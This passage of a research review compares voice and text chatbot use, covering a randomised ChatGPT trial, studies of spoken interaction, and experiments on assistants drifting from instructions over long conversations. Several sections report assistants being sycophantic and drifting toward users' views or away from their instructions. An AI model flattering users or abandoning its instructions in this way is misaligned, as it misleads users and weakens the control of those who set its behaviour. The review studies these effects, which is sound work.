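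Phang and colleagues studied heavy users with at least 14 days of activity. For each user, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier, then fitted a straight line to see whether that share rose or fell over time. For most users, it stayed level or fell. A small number had a rising share, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the person's life had caused the increase.

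How people entered the group makes the falling trends hard to interpret. Someone who joins on one of their busiest days is likely to use ChatGPT less afterwards, and emotional content may fall along with use. OpenAI also only began following people once they were heavy users, so it would have missed any change in their first weeks of use.

These trends run across days and conversations, whereas drift happens within one conversation. A person might become more affectionate towards ChatGPT over two months of short chats, none long enough for the assistant to drift. Conversely, an assistant might drift in every long session and start afresh in the next one.

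### Who uses voice, and where

People who want company may choose to speak, while those who need a spreadsheet formula will probably type. Phang and colleagues think this choice explains much of the difference in affective cues between voice and text, because they found no clear evidence of more such cues in voice when they randomly assigned people to one or the other.

The type of device also complicates comparisons of voice with text. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025 and found that use depends heavily on the device. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour and in every month, and people wanted advice as well as information. If people speak mostly on phones and type mostly on computers, differences between voice and text will partly reflect differences between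 conversations about health and conversations about office work. Comparing spoken and typed conversations on phones alone would remove some of this difference, but none of the published comparisons does so.

Voice and text conversations have also become harder to separate since OpenAI collected its data. Since November 2025, people have been able to use ChatGPT's voice mode inside the ordinary chat window, according to *ChatGPT Gets seamless voice mode* (2025). Microsoft encourages people to start a chat by voice on a phone and continue it in text at their desk. A company that counts conversations has to decide how to classify mixed ones. If it labels every conversation with at least one spoken turn "voice", long conversations will be more likely to get that label because they have more turns in which someone might speak. Voice conversations would then be longer on average even if speaking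 had no effect on length.

Finally, companies decide which results to release. Google and Microsoft published their comparisons while promoting voice features, and both presented longer or busier conversations as a sign that people liked the product. According to its support pages, Microsoft also measures how often people abandon voice chats, but its announcement included only the comparison of exchanges. Both numbers matter for judging typical use, because if half of the people who try voice give up before getting a reply, and a company leaves those attempts out of its average, the remaining sessions can look long even though the typical attempt was very short.

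## The randomised trial of voice and text ChatGPT

When people choose whether to talk or type, a difference between spoken and typed conversations may come from the people rather than the form of input. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI removed that choice in a four-week randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account, and Phang and colleagues cover the same trial alongside their data from the ChatGPT platform.

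### Nine groups over 28 days

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a service that finds paid participants for studies, and 981 of them completed the trial. Each participant got a new ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who finished received $100. OpenAI describes the trial as pre-registered, meaning the researchers put their questions on record before collecting data.

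The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes. The text group had Advanced Voice Mode switched off. The other two groups used Advanced Voice Mode with different personalities, which the researchers created by adding a few sentences to its standard instructions. They told the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. They told the neutral voice to be formal and efficient, and to keep its emotions in check whatever the user's state.

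The trial also randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of task. Some received a personal prompt each day, such as asking ChatGPT to help them reflect on a treasured memory. Others received a practical one, such as asking for help with a household budget. The rest could talk about anything. The three modes and three kinds of task made nine groups, which averaged 109 people at the end of the trial, with 99 in the smallest.

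More than six in ten recruits did not complete the trial, so randomisation gives less assurance that the final groups were comparable. If people who disliked talking to a machine dropped out of the voice groups, those who stayed would be keener on it than the average recruit. The similar sizes of the final groups suggest that dropout did not differ greatly between modes, but the kinds of people who stayed could still differ.

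The completion rules could also have affected the voice and text groups differently. Participants had to fill in the main surveys, could not miss the daily survey more than three days in a row, and needed at least 10 conversations in their assigned mode. Fang and colleagues also excluded people who averaged fewer than 10 messages a session. Typists tend to send fewer, longer messages, so this last rule may have excluded people with short sessions more often if they typed than if they spoke.

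### Daily use by mode and task

According to estimates in the first version of the paper (March 2025), people in both voice groups used ChatGPT for longer each day than people in the text group.

| Mode | Personality | Average minutes a day | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nothing added | 4.35 | – |
| Neutral voice | Formal, emotionally distant | 5.56 | 28 per cent more |
| Engaging voice | Lively, emotionally expressive | 6.16 | 42 per cent more |

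These differences are far smaller than the one Google reported when it claimed that Gemini Live conversations were five times as long as typed ones. Google's users chose when to talk, so the trial is better evidence of the effect of speaking itself. It suggests that the effect is one or two minutes a day under the trial's conditions.

The choice of topic affected daily use about as much as the choice between the neutral voice and text. People who could talk about anything averaged 6.02 minutes a day, about a minute more than the two groups with set prompts (4.92 and 5.12). The difference between the neutral voice and text was 1.21 minutes.

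A few heavy users could account for much of the extra time. Phang and colleagues report that most participants aimed mainly to meet the daily minimum, while a small number went far beyond it. If nine people in ten used the engaging voice for exactly five minutes a day, the tenth would need only about 17 minutes a day to raise the average to 6.16 minutes.

There is some evidence that a minority of participants did matter. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time, the most common condition in the tenth with the most time was the engaging voice with no set task. If mode and task had made no difference, about 11 of the roughly 98 people in that tenth would have come from each of the nine conditions.

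Among people with no set task, casual conversation and small talk made up a larger share of heavier users' conversations. People with the engaging voice were also significantly more likely to make small talk than those in the other two modes, and they asked fewer factual questions. To classify topics, Phang and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each conversation in a sentence and a smaller model sort the summaries into 15 categories.

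This is the trial's best evidence that a voice assistant can change what people talk about, even when they did not choose voice. Sound may not have been the cause, because an assistant instructed to be captivating might also have drawn people into small talk in text.

### How the researchers estimated time

The researchers used one rule to estimate time spent in all three groups, because text had no equivalent of the recording lengths they could have added up for the voice groups. If the next message came less than a minute later, they counted the gap between the two messages. Otherwise, they counted 15 seconds.

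The rule gives sensible results when someone sends a message and goes to lunch, but works badly for anyone who needs slightly more than a minute to read and write.

| Time until the next message | Time counted |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 55 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 70 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 3 minutes | 15 seconds |

Suppose the woman with the job offer takes 70 seconds to read the assistant's reply and type her next message. The rule counts this as 15 seconds, but if she had taken 55 seconds, it would have counted all 55. If she takes 70 seconds six times, the rule counts those seven minutes as a minute and a half. If someone else talks for seven minutes, with a new message every 20 seconds, it counts all seven. The spoken conversation would appear almost five times as long as the typed one, although both took the same time.

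Even infrequent errors of this kind could matter. The gap between text and the engaging voice was 1.81 minutes a day, or 109 seconds. Each 70-second pause loses 55 seconds, so two a day in the text group would account for the whole gap if the voice times were accurate. The gap for the neutral voice was 73 seconds, so a single 90-second pause a day would be enough.

Phang and colleagues compared the rule's estimates for voice conversations with the actual length of the audio and found that it broadly captured their length but tended to underestimate it. The rule can undercount a spoken answer that runs for more than a minute, just as it can undercount the time a slow typist spends on a message. The comparison between voice and text depends on how much more time the rule missed in typed conversations than in spoken ones. The researchers had no recordings to check the text group, but they expect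 the rule to underestimate typed use more.

The text group's average of 4.35 minutes suggests that the rule did leave out some of their typing, and perhaps much of it. The button for the daily survey appeared only after five minutes, and participants could not skip the survey for long, so they had good reason to keep the chat open until then. Missed days could explain some of the shortfall, as could people who opened a chat and waited for the button.

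The ranking of users has the same weakness. A slow, thoughtful typist could spend as long with ChatGPT as anyone in the heaviest tenth of users and still rank well below that group. This makes it harder to tell how much of the engaging voice's prominence in the heaviest tenth came from longer use.

### Affective cues when people could not choose the mode

Phang and colleagues hypothesised that real-time speech would encourage more emotional use of ChatGPT than text. The platform data seemed to support this, since most of their classifiers gave positive results 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. But in the trial, where the researchers assigned the mode, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more affective cues in their conversations.

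The engaging voice produced more cues than the neutral one, as expected from its instructions. The classifiers for user messages did not show the same difference, so it is not clear that users responded in kind. More surprisingly, the assistant's messages in the text group triggered the classifiers more often than those of either voice, even though the engaging voice was instructed to express its feelings.

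Fang and colleagues counted cues by message, so that result does not depend on counting whole conversations, which favours long ones. A joint summary from the MIT Media Lab reports that text users showed more affective cues than voice users when averaged across messages. But counting by message can favour text, because a long written reply has more room for a sympathetic remark or a personal question than two spoken sentences do. Text could therefore score higher per message even if it had no more affective cues per word.

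The trial therefore supports Phang and colleagues' explanation of the platform data, that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. If speaking aloud were enough to make conversations several times as emotional, the hundreds of people assigned to speak should have shown some sign of it.

When people choose between voice and text, lonely people may prefer voice in general, or the same person may type at work and talk to ChatGPT on a bad evening. Random assignment removes both effects, so the trial cannot show which matters more.

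A smaller effect of voice could still exist. The trial assigned topics to two-thirds of the participants and assigned every participant to voice or text. Phang and colleagues expect such constraints to reduce emotional use, which they think is mostly voluntary. The cues on the platform also come largely from a small minority of users, and the paid participants may include few people like them.

Self-selection may lead to more drift in spoken sessions on the platform even if speech itself has no effect. This could happen if long, emotional conversations make assistants drift and the people who have them prefer to talk. Making those people type might not help them, since they might have the same conversations in writing.

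### Loneliness, dependence and problematic use

The trial's main outcomes concerned the participants, not the assistant. Fang and colleagues used four questionnaires:

- Loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4.
- Social contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5.
- Emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5.
- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, which covers signs of addiction such as preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control.

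They took the first loneliness and social contact scores before the trial began. The first scores for dependence and problematic use came at the end of week 1, because people needed some experience of the chatbot to answer, so any change in the first few days is missing from those two measures. (Nearly 70 per cent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and the novelty would have been greatest in that week.)

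Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could have happened anyway.

What the trial found about voice depends on how the analysis treats time spent. A simplified version of the statistical model is:

outcome = *a* + *bV* + *ct* + *dVt*

Here *V* is 1 for a voice user and 0 for a text user, and *t* is daily minutes. Without the interaction (the last term), the model estimates the same difference between voice and text, *b*, for light and heavy users. With it, the difference is *b* + *dt*, which can change with use. If *b* were −0.2 and *d* were 0.02 on the loneliness scale, voice users would be less lonely than text users at five minutes a day, equally lonely at ten and lonelier at fifteen. A model without the interaction would combine these differences into one number,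 which might be close to zero.

The first version of the paper reported that, controlling for time spent, both voice groups had significantly less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than the text group. But the advantage shrank at high levels of use. People who used the neutral voice for longer had significantly more problematic use than text users, and socialised less. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral one, although it was designed to draw people in.

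The revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), no longer presents these results as its main finding. The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned mode or task on any of the four outcomes. The first version's well-known claim that voice protects people from loneliness at first and harms them later should therefore carry little weight.

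There was already reason to doubt comparisons between voice and text users who spent the same time on ChatGPT. The mode people were assigned may have changed how long they used it, and if so, comparing them this way undoes part of the randomisation. Eight minutes a day was much further above the average for the text group than for the engaging voice group, so people who used ChatGPT that long in the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they wanted company.

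The rule for estimating time makes this worse if it undercounted typing, because a text user with an estimated eight minutes would then have spent longer than a voice user with the same estimate. Longer use was associated with worse outcomes throughout the trial, so text users would look worse off than voice users "at the same level of use" even if the mode had no effect.

The revised paper still finds that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned modes and tasks but not hours of use. Phang and colleagues found that participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and that those who used it more had larger falls in social contact (−0.217). Heavy use could reduce contact with other people, or people whose social lives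 are already shrinking could turn to a chatbot. The revised paper also links greater trust in the chatbot, and greater social attraction to it, with more dependence and more problematic use.

### Personality, typing and the daily minimum

The voice and text groups differed in personality as well as in the form of conversation, because both voices had an added personality and text had none. The gap of 0.6 minutes a day between the two voices suggests that personality may affect time spent even when the form stays the same. The gap between the neutral voice and text therefore combines the effects of speech and of a colder manner, which may have worked in opposite directions. If people tire of a distant assistant sooner, they would have spent longer with an ordinary ChatGPT voice than with the neutral one. Separating these effects would have required a voice group with the standard personality,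 or text groups with the two added ones.

The results on affective cues have the same problem. An instruction to keep emotions in check would lower the neutral voice's score regardless of how voice assistants usually behave. The comparison of what users said is more informative, because the trial did not assign users a personality.

People in the voice groups could also type, because the researchers could disable voice for the text group but could not disable text on the platform for the others. Completing the trial required only 10 voice conversations, so someone could have talked on 10 days, typed on the other 18 and still counted as a voice user. Any such typing would make the groups more alike and hide part of a real effect.

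The five-minute minimum would also have made the time spent in voice and text more alike. Someone who would normally type for one minute and someone who would normally talk for three both had to stay for five, and most participants did not stay much longer. A trial with no minimum might have found a larger ratio of voice time to text time, or a smaller one if many people had tried voice briefly and given up.

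The minimum and the typing by voice users probably shrank the measured gap, while the rule for estimating time probably widened it. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the 28 and 42 per cent differences are reasonable evidence that voice did not increase daily use several-fold in this setting, and weaker evidence that it increased use at all.

The setting also differed from a car journey, where hands-free conversations can most easily run long. Participants had to complete a survey after each daily session, which they could hardly have done while driving. People may also talk longer to GPT-Live, which doesn't make them take turns, than they did to Advanced Voice Mode.

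### Daily minutes and session length

Minutes per day do not show how long anyone talked without a break. A daily average of 12 minutes might mean one 12-minute session or four short ones. Stored memory, which was on in every group, could have carried some material between sessions.

The totals suggest that most conversations were short. The 981 participants had 31,857 conversations in 28 days, or about 32 each. Daily use averaged roughly 5.4 minutes across the three modes, which comes to about 150 minutes per person over the trial and between four and five minutes per conversation. At the token rates OpenAI publishes for its Realtime API, five minutes of talk split evenly between user and assistant would take up about 5,000 tokens, or 4 per cent of a current voice model's context window. Even if the true times were double these estimates, a typical conversation would have ended long before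 the window was full.

The trial therefore offers evidence on whether people talk for longer than they type, the first link between voice and drift, but only in daily totals. It did not measure how long unbroken sessions lasted, and we can't tell from minutes alone how much material reached the model.

The trial also did not measure drift, and its classifiers were not designed to detect it. The engaging voice was following its instructions when it mirrored a user's emotions, so even strong mirroring would not count as drift unless it increased. To detect whether the assistant agreed more as a conversation went on, the researchers would have had to compare its early and late replies to similar claims, in conversations long enough for a change to develop.

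## Laboratory and field studies of how people speak to machines

Researchers have used transcripts of spoken and typed conversations to measure how much people say, which the ChatGPT trial's daily minutes do not show.

### Words and minutes

In autumn 2025, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues had language models interview people in Germany about migration policy (*AI Conversational Interviewing*, 2026). They randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak to the interviewer, type to it or choose between the two. The interviewer worked through a guide of open questions and followed up on the answers.

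| Measure | Voice | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Words per respondent, average | 609 | 300 |
| Words per respondent, median | 556 | 222 |
| Minutes, average | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Minutes, median | 9.6 | 9.9 |

People who spoke produced about twice as many words as people who typed, in roughly the same time. The typed interviews lasted longer on average, partly because of a few very long sessions in which people probably paused.

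Random assignment only partly protects this comparison from bias. The figures are grouped by the mode people used, so they include people who chose their mode. The voice interviewer ran on OpenAI's end-to-end gpt-realtime and the chat interviewer on GPT-4o, and the two may have asked different follow-up questions. Dropout was highest among people who had to speak, and the word counts come only from completed interviews, so they exclude anyone who dropped out.

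Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, found a similar ratio of spoken to typed words using one system for both modes. They analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and a chatbot that always took the opposing side. The students chose whether to speak or type in each debate, but 92 per cent did both, so the analysis could compare the same student's spoken and typed debates. Speaking added about 263 words to a student's side of the debate, which averaged 375 words across both modes. This works out at roughly 510 words spoken and 250 typed.

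The number of messages rose by at most about a fifth, so most of the extra words came from longer messages. Many of those words were repeats, as spoken debates had only 48 more distinct words, not counting common ones such as "the". The students still covered a wider range of ideas when they spoke, although those with a lot to say about a topic may have chosen to speak for that reason.

The same pattern appears with human interviewers. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* (2022) found that interviews by audio or video produced nearly twice as many words as chats and written surveys. The doubling probably comes from speaking, then, rather than anything particular to AI.

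*Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, a 2015 experiment, compared text and voice interviews conducted by both human and automated interviewers. The text interviews took much longer than the voice interviews but had fewer turns. People answering by text can put the phone down between questions, so they may spend only part of that time on the interview.

These results support the claim that talking puts more material into the context (the second link between voice and drift) better than the claim that people talk for longer (the first link). But the amounts are small. The 309 extra words in the German interviews would add about 400 tokens to a transcript, or 0.3 per cent of a 128,000-token window.

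### How long spoken conversations last

Driving should give hands-free conversations the most opportunity to run long. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, recruited 32 drivers to use Gemini Live on public roads in Maryland. In the longer of two conversation tasks, drivers could pick any topic. They had to complete at least two exchanges and could then continue until they were satisfied.

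The researchers expected these conversations to last about three minutes, but they averaged just over two. Too few went past six minutes or 14 turns to analyse what happened after that. Two minutes of continuous speech would take up about 3,000 tokens at the rate for Google's Live API, or a little over 2 per cent of the context window.

This is evidence for short sessions, but the drivers were doing assigned tasks with an experimenter in the car and had several more conversations to complete. Someone driving alone for ninety minutes with a job offer to think about has more reason to keep talking.

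Other spoken conversations lasted longer, mostly because researchers designed them that way. Frantzi and colleagues limited their conversations about feminism to 12 minutes, and the average was 10.4. In *Souffleur*, Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) had 48 people talk to an assistant on their phones to plan something or reflect on a hard week. Participants could finish after four minutes, and the software ended the conversation at seven.

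| Study | Conversation | What limited it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | Feminism | 12-minute limit | 10.4 minutes on average |
| Wuttke and colleagues | Migration policy | Interview guide | Median of 9.6 minutes |
| Wolter and colleagues | Planning or reflection | Finish button after 4 minutes, cut-off at 7 | Mostly 4 to 7 minutes |
| Monk and colleagues | Topics chosen by the driver | Driver's satisfaction, after two exchanges | Just over 2 minutes on average |

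None of these studies measured how long people talk to a current assistant without a break when nobody has asked them to, so the studies cannot show whether the 30- to 40-minute walks that OpenAI's Atty Eleti described are typical of keen users or very rare.

They do provide a check on how fast talk accumulates. Conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,310 words from both sides. Those in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), which contains about 200 recorded conversations between people and AI agents, averaged 1,664 words in 13 minutes of speech. Both rates are just under 130 words a minute, somewhat slower than the 150 assumed in the earlier example of ten minutes of talk. At the measured rate, the ten-minute conversation would produce a transcript of about 1,700 tokens instead of 2,000.

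Logs from 2010s smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo, are mainly of historical interest here because most exchanges lasted only one or two turns. Researchers can use the logs to measure how often people speak to a machine, but not how long they would talk to one that could hold a conversation.

People can also spend more total time with a device because they use it more often, even if each interaction is barely longer. In the 2022 study *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*, seven older adults had a talking robot at home for 20 days. In the second ten days, the robot also shared things about itself. Average total interaction time rose from 113 to 256 seconds, mostly because the number of interactions nearly doubled. Each interaction lengthened only from about 20 seconds to 24. The study had no comparison group, so the increase could also reflect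 people getting used to the robot.

### What keeps a spoken session going

Speaking removes the work of typing, which seems to matter more as a conversation goes on. In the German interviews, typed answers shortened much more than spoken ones after about the tenth turn, which Wuttke and colleagues interpret as fatigue. Follow-up questions may also be easier to ask aloud. In *Hey Dashboard!* (2025), people learning to use a data dashboard often preferred asking them by voice to using a mouse or keyboard.

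The assistant can prolong a session by ending its replies with a question. Wolter and colleagues instructed their assistant to ask one short question in each reply, and Frantzi and colleagues told theirs to encourage further dialogue. How often an assistant asks questions can also depend heavily on the model. When Wuttke and colleagues pre-tested GPT-5 with instructions they had developed for GPT-4o, it asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became excessively long, and they went back to GPT-4o. If a company's voice and text products differ in how often they ask questions, sessions could be longer in one product than in the other even if people had no preference for speaking.

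A machine's silence can make people talk more or less. Before their experiment, Wolter and colleagues tried ordinary voice recorders while driving to work. They described the lack of any response as a "brick wall" that pressured them to keep talking. But a long wait for an answer may make someone give up. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, agents took 3.8 seconds on average to start replying, compared with about a quarter of a second between people, and the longest delay was 37 seconds.

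### What ends one early

Technical trouble is the best-documented reason people stop. In the German study, 56 per cent of voice users reported no difficulty giving answers, compared with 79 per cent of chat users. These figures include people who gave up. Some voice users complained that the interviewer replied too soon or too late, and in a pre-test it interrupted people who were still thinking.

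Speech recognition errors may lengthen a session before they lead the user to end it, because people have to repeat themselves. When one person testing an early version of Wolter and colleagues' system was making a list of songs, the software never correctly transcribed one of the titles, which was in Low German, and she had to correct it aloud.

Outside interruptions give people a chance to end a conversation. Partway through each conversation, Wolter and colleagues paused the assistant and showed a game of tic-tac-toe for about a minute. Of the 46 people with complete data, seven ended the conversation within 15 seconds after the game. One explained that the option to finish had become available, "so I ended it". The other 39 started speaking again after about three seconds, nearly always on the same topic. A red light or a phone call might have a similar effect on a driver, although people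 in a paid study have less reason to continue than people with a real problem.

Talking also takes attention. Monk and colleagues had drivers press a switch whenever they felt a vibration on their collarbone. Drivers missed 29 per cent of the vibrations while following a map and 43 per cent during the longer Gemini Live conversations, about the same as on a hands-free phone call. The miss rate didn't rise as conversations went on, so the study found no sign of mental fatigue building up in the first six minutes. Two of the five authors worked for Google.

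In the German study, most participants who could choose between voice and text chat picked chat, while those who chose voice were especially positive about the interview afterwards. Wuttke and colleagues' data cannot show how much of the preference for chat came from technical problems, familiarity or a wish not to be overheard.

### Privacy and disclosure

In the 2015 smartphone experiment, people disclosed more sensitive information by text than by voice, whether a person or an automated system was asking. Typing an answer about one's sex life avoids the risk that other people in the room will overhear it.

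That experiment asked set survey questions, and people may behave differently when they raise a subject themselves. The woman in the car also has more privacy than someone on a train. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that speech makes people more open in general. It also fits the ChatGPT trial, which found no clear increase in affective cues among people assigned to voice.

People may disclose slightly more to a machine that shows signs of listening. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared a robot that gave no such signs with one that made small listening noises and one that also used active listening. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much people disclosed. A second analysis tested for a steady increase across the groups and found weak trends for facts and feelings but none for thoughts. Voice assistants that say "mhmm" could therefore draw out slightly more, but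 the evidence is thin.

### How much the assistant says

The difference in length between an assistant's voice and text replies varies greatly between products. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when assistants give protective advice, compared replies in the companies' voice and text interfaces. The median voice reply was 2.9 times shorter than the text reply for Claude, 9.2 times shorter for both Gemini and Grok, and about the same length for GPT.

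Suppose someone types 100 words and gets 400 back, and would say 200 words if speaking. Applying those ratios over the same number of exchanges gives very different contexts:

| Conversation | User's words | Assistant's words | Total | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20 per cent |
| Spoken, replies equally long | 200 | 400 | 600 | 33 per cent |
| Spoken, replies 2.9 times shorter | 200 | 138 | 338 | 59 per cent |
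| Spoken, replies 9.2 times shorter | 200 | 43 | 243 | 82 per cent |

Voice could therefore halve the number of words in the context while making most of them the user's. The assistant should then drift less if the total amount of text matters, but its agreement with the user could build up more if the user's share of the text matters.

In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, people and agents spoke for almost the same amount of time, but the agents talked faster, so people supplied 41 per cent of the words. Voice assistants can also be long-winded. *EgoVoice* (2026) compared a human instructor with systems that guide people through physical tasks. The instructor averaged 8.3 words per utterance, while Gemini Live averaged 24 and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 averaged 52. The existing systems tended to still be talking when the person began the next step.

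The way people speak can also affect the model. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) rewrote test questions in a casual spoken style and gave them to a small text model, Llama 3.1 8B. The average prompt grew from 170 to 210 tokens, and the model answered less accurately. Adding filler words to the clean questions lowered accuracy, but removing them from the spoken versions did not restore it, so the rest of the phrasing mattered too. A cascaded assistant might therefore make more mistakes when users speak than when they type, starting from the first exchange, before any drift.

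### Noticing mistakes by ear

Listeners may miss more errors and contradictions than readers, because they have to remember earlier answers instead of scrolling back to compare them. None of these studies tested this by giving both groups the same mistakes.

When Wolter and colleagues asked participants to summarise the conversation afterwards, the participants mentioned about a quarter of its main points, or fewer than two out of seven. They had the words or a short outline on the screen throughout and reported looking at it often, so having text available did not ensure good recall. However, many summaries were only 20 or 30 words long, and people may have remembered more than they wrote. The study had no group that typed, so it can't show whether speech made recall worse.

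The screen did help some people find their place. After the game, six of the 22 people with an ordinary transcript said they had looked at it to see where they were, which a driver cannot safely do.

*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) played people's transcribed speech back to them and changed the audio when the recogniser's confidence in its result was low. This helped them detect errors, but the paper notes that driving or exercising could affect how well people do so. The method flags only possible transcription errors, so it would not catch an assistant confidently agreeing with a bad plan.

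### Trust, persuasion and flattery

Hearing an answer may make people trust it more. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the United States received answers from a simulated language model, either as text alone or as text with speech. Those who also heard the answers found the system more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. Both groups could read the answers, so the difference came from the added speech.

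*When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on podcasts and other audio, cites earlier research in which listeners judged trustworthiness partly by a speaker's delivery. Listeners could likewise trust a fluent synthetic voice when its answer is wrong, since it need not hesitate.

Language models can change people's minds through speech, but it is unclear whether speech is more persuasive than text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had 24 people discuss a proposition with a language model by voice for four turns, while 32 others did so in text. Both groups changed their minds more than people in control conversations. The voice group could read a transcript during the conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about hands-free use.

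Frantzi and colleagues' much larger experiment had no text group. Participants rated on a 0-to-10 scale whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Compared with people who only recorded their views, those who talked to an assistant arguing "not far enough" moved 0.96 points in that direction. An assistant arguing "too far" moved people 0.38 points the other way. Even an assistant with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

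A second language model classified at least 87 per cent of the conversations in each group as sycophantic. Sycophancy was not associated with larger changes of opinion, but people in the sycophantic conversations felt that the assistant agreed with them more, found it more persuasive and enjoyed the conversation more. This comparison relies on the few conversations not classified as sycophantic, and people reading the replies rather than hearing them might have reacted in the same way.

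Each conversation was judged for sycophancy only once, so these results cannot show whether sycophancy increased as the conversation went on. The researchers did track changes from turn to turn, using software that measures how similar two passages are in meaning. Overall, users' turns moved further from the opening of the conversation than the assistant's did. One exception was the assistant told to argue that feminism had gone too far. Its turns moved steadily away from the opening and, late in the conversation, became more similar to the user's.

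That could be an early sign of drift in speech, but the estimates for the latest turns are very uncertain, and an assistant can repeat a user's point to dispute it. Frantzi and colleagues' assistant was also a cascaded system, so the same change might have occurred if people had typed the same words.

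## How text assistants drift over long conversations

Assistants do change over long conversations, but the change often depends more on what the user says than on the conversation's length. Researchers have mostly used typed conversations to test whether more context brings more drift, so their results apply most directly to cascaded voice assistants.

### Drift within eight exchanges

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own written instruction, such as to reply in French or to respond with lots of joy. After eight exchanges, they went back to each point in the conversation and replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do as a tourist in London. If the chatbot had been told to reply in French, software checked whether its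 answer was in French.

In 200 conversations between two chatbots, each with its own instruction, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instruction less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that chatbot's messages.

The researchers explain the drift in terms of attention, the process by which a language model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so if a model spread them evenly, a 100-token instruction would get 10 per cent of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5 per cent in one of 4,000.

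Li and colleagues found that in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, the instruction's share of the model's attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They hypothesize that this decay causes the drift, but they had only observed the two together.

If those steps matter, the number of turns could be more important than the number of words. A spoken conversation with many short exchanges would then weaken the instructions more than a typed one with the same number of words in fewer turns. But the evidence comes from an old, small model with a context window of only 4,096 tokens.

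### Longer conversations and newer models

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models the roles of fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 exchanges with them. The models gradually lost the characters' style and knowledge and answered more as they would without a role. This happened faster when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when they interviewed the character. The longest conversations were 60,000 to 110,000 tokens long, but all fitted within the models' context windows, so the models drifted even though their instructions were still in context.

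*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a similar result over 100 turns. Models told to be cold became warmer, and those told to be sarcastic became milder. A formal voice assistant, like the neutral one in the ChatGPT trial, might become friendlier during a long session. Moving back to the default isn't always harmful, because the models in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment refused dangerous requests more often as their characters faded.

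Models do not always drift from an assigned character, however. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models given an explicit character description kept to it throughout a long role-play, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. When the researchers removed the description, the models had to infer the character from the story so far, and they matched it less closely as the transcript grew.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. At each turn, they measured the gap between a model's probabilities for the next tokens and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. If *D* is the gap at one turn, they estimated its change by the next as:

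change = *a* + *bD*

When *b* is negative, large gaps tend to shrink and small ones to grow, so the gap settles around −*a*/*b*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = −0.5, it would settle around 20. But random variation also makes *b* negative, because a lower reading usually follows an unusually high one, and the conversations lasted only eight to ten turns, so the gap could be rising too slowly to detect in these data.

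Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on length in *ContextEcho*, which uses 57 real sessions between people and AI agents, mostly about software. The longest had 2,484 user turns. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model might answer that it has no preferences in a new chat, but pick Python after hours of coding. A second model scored from 0 to 3 how closely the answers matched the ordinary assistant manner.

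For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length, so any difference had to come from the history's content. When the history was one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after filler.

Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards. Most of these tests gave the model a fixed amount of history, which could have hidden growth in the gap, but tests with full histories showed the same pattern. Summarising the history also made little difference, with an average change of 0.03 points across 169 summaries. This is evidence against the idea that a voice assistant would return to its intended manner when the software shortens its context.

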